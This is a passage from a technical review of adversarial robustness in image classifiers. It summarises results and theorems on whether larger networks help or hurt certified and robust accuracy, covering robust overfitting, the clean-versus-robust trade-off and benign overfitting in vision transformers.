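| 1,024 | 64 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 130 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 512 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 51.7 | 30.0 |

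With every doubling, certified accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points and clean accuracy by 2.3 to 3.2 points. Certified accuracy showed no sign of leveling off or of jumping suddenly at some size. The share of correctly classified images that the network could certify hardly changed, from 57% at the smallest width to 58% at the largest, so most of the gain in certified accuracy came from classifying more images correctly rather than from more stable predictions.

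Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 layers added 0.6 points of certified accuracy. But the paper lists the network with 128 layers and width 2,048 twice, once at 26.8% and once at 28.9%. If both figures are correct, two runs of the same design can differ by more than the gain from doubling the parameters, so the comparison of depths is unreliable.

On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, the largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 55.9% and 40.3% for the 1-billion version. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6% certified accuracy without generated images and 40.7% with them. The largest LipNeXt, 23 times the size of BRONet, was therefore 3.6 points better than BRONet without generated images, and adding those images to BRONet gained 3.1 points. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson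 did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet, so whether the two gains would add up is unknown.

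## Can extra parameters make a network less robust?

When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson quadrupled the size of LipNeXt without adding generated images, its certified accuracy at the largest perturbation budget fell. Several theorems predict similar drops in models simple enough to solve exactly. In most of these theorems, the drop occurs because the model has more parameters than the data can determine.

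### Correct examples that raise the clean error

Nakkiran attributed the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to classifiers that are too simple. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubted that this explanation applies to deep networks, which have enough capacity to memorize even random labels. They instead investigated whether limited training data was the cause.

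Their model is linear regression without noise. The true label of an input x is x·θ*, and the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits every training example. Adversarial training adds correctly labeled examples, so one would expect it to help. Their small example has three coordinates, here with θ* = (1, 0, 1).

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1), which is off by 1 in the first weight and correct in the other two.
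2. The learner receives a second example, (1, 1, 0), whose true label is also 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the shortest way to do that is (½, ½, 1).
3. The first weight is now off by only ½, but the second, which was correct, is off by ½ too.
4. The clean error multiplies each squared mistake by the variance of that coordinate across test inputs. If the variances are 1 and 10, the clean error was 1 before the second example and is 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 after it.

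In general, if the first two true weights have a positive sum, the extra example raises the clean error exactly when

v₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > v₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances. The point (1, 1, 0) is not a small perturbation of the first example, but their general theorem covers any correctly labeled additions, including perturbations.

The harm requires more parameters than the data can determine. Here, two examples can't fully determine three weights, so the preference for short weight vectors determines the rest. A third independent example would determine all three weights and bring the error to zero. The harm also can't occur if the inputs vary equally in every direction, because preferring a short weight vector is then correct.

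This explanation implies that the clean-accuracy cost should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. They also tested robust self-training, which uses extra unlabeled images and provably never raises the clean error in their linear model. On CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra images raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. Normal training with the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the clean-accuracy cost fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

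These experiments vary the amount of data, not the number of parameters. They support the claim that a shortage of data worsens the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but they don't show that a larger network does too. Mądry and colleagues found that the trade-off improved when they widened their network.

### Fitting noiseless data too closely

The shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly can also be a poor choice under attack. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, compared this vector with ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights and therefore leaves some training error. The attacker in their study can move an input a distance ε, but only in directions that don't change its true label.

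They split the mistake in the learned weights into two parts. Let p be the squared error along the true weight vector, and q the squared length of the weights in all other directions, which have no bearing on the label. The clean error is p + q. The robust error is

p + (1 + ε²)·q + √( (8ε²/π) · q · (p + q) )

The attacker can exploit only q. A ridge penalty shrinks all the weights, which raises p but lowers q. With two parameters per training example and ε = 0.4, their formulas give:

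| Learned weights | p | q | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest exact fit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ridge penalty of 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The ridge penalty makes the model slightly worse on clean inputs and slightly better under attack. The exact fit gets much worse as parameters are added. At eight parameters per example, its robust error is 1.09, compared with 1 for a model that outputs zero for every input. The best ridge penalty grows with the number of parameters per example, much as the best TRADES weight grew with width.

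These regression models did not use adversarial training. Donhauser and colleagues note that the usual l2 version would prevent an exact fit and so act much like a ridge penalty. A classifier, by contrast, only has to get the sign right, so with enough parameters it can fit every attacked training point, and adversarial training alone doesn't prevent this.

In simulations with eight parameters per example, adversarially trained classifiers did worse on both clean and attacked inputs when the penalty was too weak. One conjecture is that a large margin on *every* training point forces the classifier to spread its weight over many coordinates, and an l-infinity attacker gains from each of them. Oddly, flipping some of the training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalized classifier, since it could no longer fit every example, though a well-chosen penalty lowered the error more.

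### Wider models under adversarial training

A linear model has one parameter per input coordinate, so adding parameters means changing the data. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, avoided this problem by using the random-features model that Bombari and colleagues also studied. The model has N hidden neurons and is trained on n examples with d input coordinates, whose labels are a linear function of the input plus noise. For adversarial training with an l2 budget ε, Hassani and Javanmard derived the exact robust error in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion.

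Without an attacker, error eventually falls as neurons are added and is lowest at infinite width. Under attack, the results depend on the budget:

- At a budget of 0.1, with 100 or 1,000 examples per input coordinate, the plots for one noise level show robust error rising with width over the whole range.
- Without noise, at budgets up to 0.5, there is a best width with more than one neuron per example, and the error grows beyond it.
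- At budgets of 1 or more, the error rises to a peak and then falls, but it never drops below the error of a model that always answers zero.

Hassani and Javanmard suggest that a small model may fail to fit some training labels but still have a small Lipschitz constant, which matters more when an attacker can move each example anywhere within its neighborhood.

The result for large budgets is less alarming than it looks, because hardly any model could do well on that task. Before noise, a typical label has a size of about 1, and an attacker with a budget of 1 can change the true function's output by 1. Without noise, the true function therefore has a robust error of 1, the same as always predicting zero. With a noise variance of 0.5, its robust error is about 2.6, while always predicting zero gives 1.5. The results for small budgets are better evidence that width can hurt, but the true function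 there is linear, so extra neurons can contribute little, whereas image classification may well need them.

### Robust networks that are out of reach

Extra parameters could also fail to help because no practical number is enough. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied ReLU networks on two well-separated classes. Mild overparameterization is enough for high robust accuracy on the training set, but a constant gap remains on new data unless the network's size is exponential in the input dimension d. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, a size of exp(O(k)) is enough.

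A d-dimensional cube has room for exponentially many small balls that don't touch. If each ball can carry either label, a class of networks that can be robust for every labeling must have a VC dimension exponential in d. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so a ReLU class needs exponentially many parameters to do this. Being robust on the training set alone is easier because it involves only n balls.

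The theorem describes a worst case. Two well-separated clusters need only a linear classifier, and the labels of photographs are not arbitrary. The bound for k dimensions is also hard to apply. For the published estimate of 40 dimensions for ImageNet, e^40 is about 2 × 10^17, but the constant in the exponent is unspecified and the bound gives only a sufficient network size. The theorem limits what a modest increase in network size can guarantee, but does not imply that the increase is harmful.

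Training may also fail to find a robust network of a given size even when one exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example for ordinary training of two-layer ReLU networks. In a simplified version, the m training points have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. A network with one neuron per point can classify each point correctly under any perturbation up to a size proportional to √d. Ordinary training instead tends toward the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. The neurons then line up with or against a single direction, the sum of all the training points, each multiplied by its label.

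A linear classifier that uses this direction fits every point, but its boundary passes within about √(d/m) of each one. With m = 1,000 points, that distance is about 1/32 of √d. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of neurons, which is consistent with the finding that even wide networks have almost no robust accuracy after ordinary training. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) similarly argues that a network trained to minimize its training error learns simple features that are easy to fit and neglects more complex robust ones. Adversarial training changes what the network minimizes, so neither argument directly applies to it.

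### Robust overfitting and width

Deep networks clearly show one of the predicted harms. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter showed that long adversarial training makes networks less robust on new images, whereas test performance usually keeps improving throughout ordinary training. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

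"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" found that robust test accuracy peaked during training and then fell on every data set tested, and named this robust overfitting. With perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy fell 6.6 points from its peak to the end of training on SVHN and 6.7 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 4/255 it fell 22.8 points, though accuracy there fluctuated a lot between epochs.

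The remedy was early stopping, which meant holding out 1,000 training images and keeping the version of the network that was most robust on them. For a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the version that was most robust on the test images. Data augmentation and penalties on large weights did not clearly improve on this when used alone. Only extra unlabeled images, combined with early stopping, brought a large further gain.

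Much of the apparent progress in training methods had also come from early stopping. The 2019 TRADES result came from a network taken shortly after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues also stopped ordinary PGD training at its best point, it reached 56.8% robust accuracy under their attack, compared with 55.0% for TRADES.

Longer training and greater width both let a network fit its training set more closely, so one might expect width to make robust overfitting worse. They tested this by training wide residual networks of depth 28 at a range of widths. The two largest sizes they report in numbers are:

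| Width multiplier | Robust accuracy, best point | Robust accuracy, end of training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 7.0 |

Doubling the width raised robust accuracy by 1.4 percentage points at the best checkpoint and 2.6 at the end of training. The wider network still overfitted, but it was ahead throughout. Both columns slightly overstate robustness, because they come from a 10-step attack, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the test images.

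The networks trained to the end showed double descent. As width increased, their robust error fell, then rose, then fell again once the width multiplier passed about 5. Extra parameters therefore made fully trained networks less robust in a middle range of widths. But robust accuracy at the best point of each run kept improving with width.

Robust overfitting probably distorted some earlier comparisons of network size. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Mądry and colleagues, only the wide network fitted its attacked training images closely. Training to the end could therefore have hurt it more, and its small lead in robust accuracy might have been larger with early stopping.

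### Exact fits that do no harm

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits its training data exactly, including the noise, and still does well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) that this can happen under adversarial training in a simplified transformer with one attention layer.

Each of their inputs consists of M patches. One patch contains a signal vector μ that determines the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can move every patch by a distance of up to τ. The signal-to-noise ratio is

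SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

where σ is the noise level and d the number of values in a patch. The outcome depends on the attacker's reach:

- If τ is below roughly ‖μ‖/log(d_h), where d_h is the width of the attention layer, attention learns to pick out the signal patch. A good fit on both training and test data requires N·SNR² to be at least some constant, where N is the number of training examples.
- If τ is larger but still well below ‖μ‖, the attention weights stay nearly equal and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It then needs more data or a stronger signal, and M times as many training steps.
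- If τ reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can erase the signal, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two cases the robust training loss can come arbitrarily close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

for some constant C.

The theorem requires far more dimensions than real images have. Its conditions imply that d must exceed N⁴, even before counting constants and logarithmic factors. A patch of 16 by 16 color pixels has 768 values, which would allow about five training images. The labels in this model are also always correct, so the network never has to fit label noise, and the law of robustness doesn't apply.

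The experiments go beyond those conditions. Zhang, Ding and colleagues added noise to images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and trained small transformers on up to 10,000 of them. They also trained the last attention layer of a standard ViT-B. Clean and robust error both fell when they used more images or less noise. But they did not vary the network's size, so the experiments don't test whether extra parameters are harmless.

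Earlier proofs established benign overfitting under adversarial training for linear classifiers and two-layer networks. According to the summary by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, Hao and Zhang reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 for linear and kernel regression. When the labels contain substantial noise, models that fit the noise become steeper and less robust. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about noise.

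The negative theorems also concern particular solutions, such as the shortest weight vector. They don't rule out other exact fits that are more robust, as *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out about earlier work. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) constructs overparameterized networks with almost no adversarial training error and good robust accuracy on new data, provided the classes are well separated and the perturbations small enough. The capacity required depends on how smooth the true function is. The proof doesn't establish that training finds these networks, and the robust overfitting of real networks suggests that it often doesn't.

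### Which predicted harms appear in deep networks?

| Prediction | Where theory predicts it | Evidence in deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data raises the clean-accuracy cost | Linear regression | Seen on CIFAR-10 |
| An exact fit is less robust than an earlier stop | Linear regression and classification | Seen on several image data sets and at every width tested |
| Larger models need stronger regularization | Linear regression | Seen with TRADES, though the best weight is uncertain |
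| Ordinary training misses robust solutions | Two-layer networks | Consistent with the near-zero accuracy of normally trained networks under PGD |
| Robust error grows with width | Random features | Seen in a middle range of widths after full training, and in LipNeXt at the largest budget without generated images |
| A wide model does worse than a constant answer | Random features with large budgets | Not seen at the usual budgets |
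| Robust test accuracy needs exponential size | Worst-case data | Untested |

The prediction that robust error grows with width most directly opposes "larger is better", and it has the weakest support. When Gowal and colleagues compared twelve networks, the largest was the most robust, with or without extra training photographs. Early stopping could hide a harmful effect of width, because it discards the stage of training in which overfitting reduces robustness. But Rice and colleagues found that a network of width 20 was still more robust than one of width 10 at the end of training, after both had overfitted.
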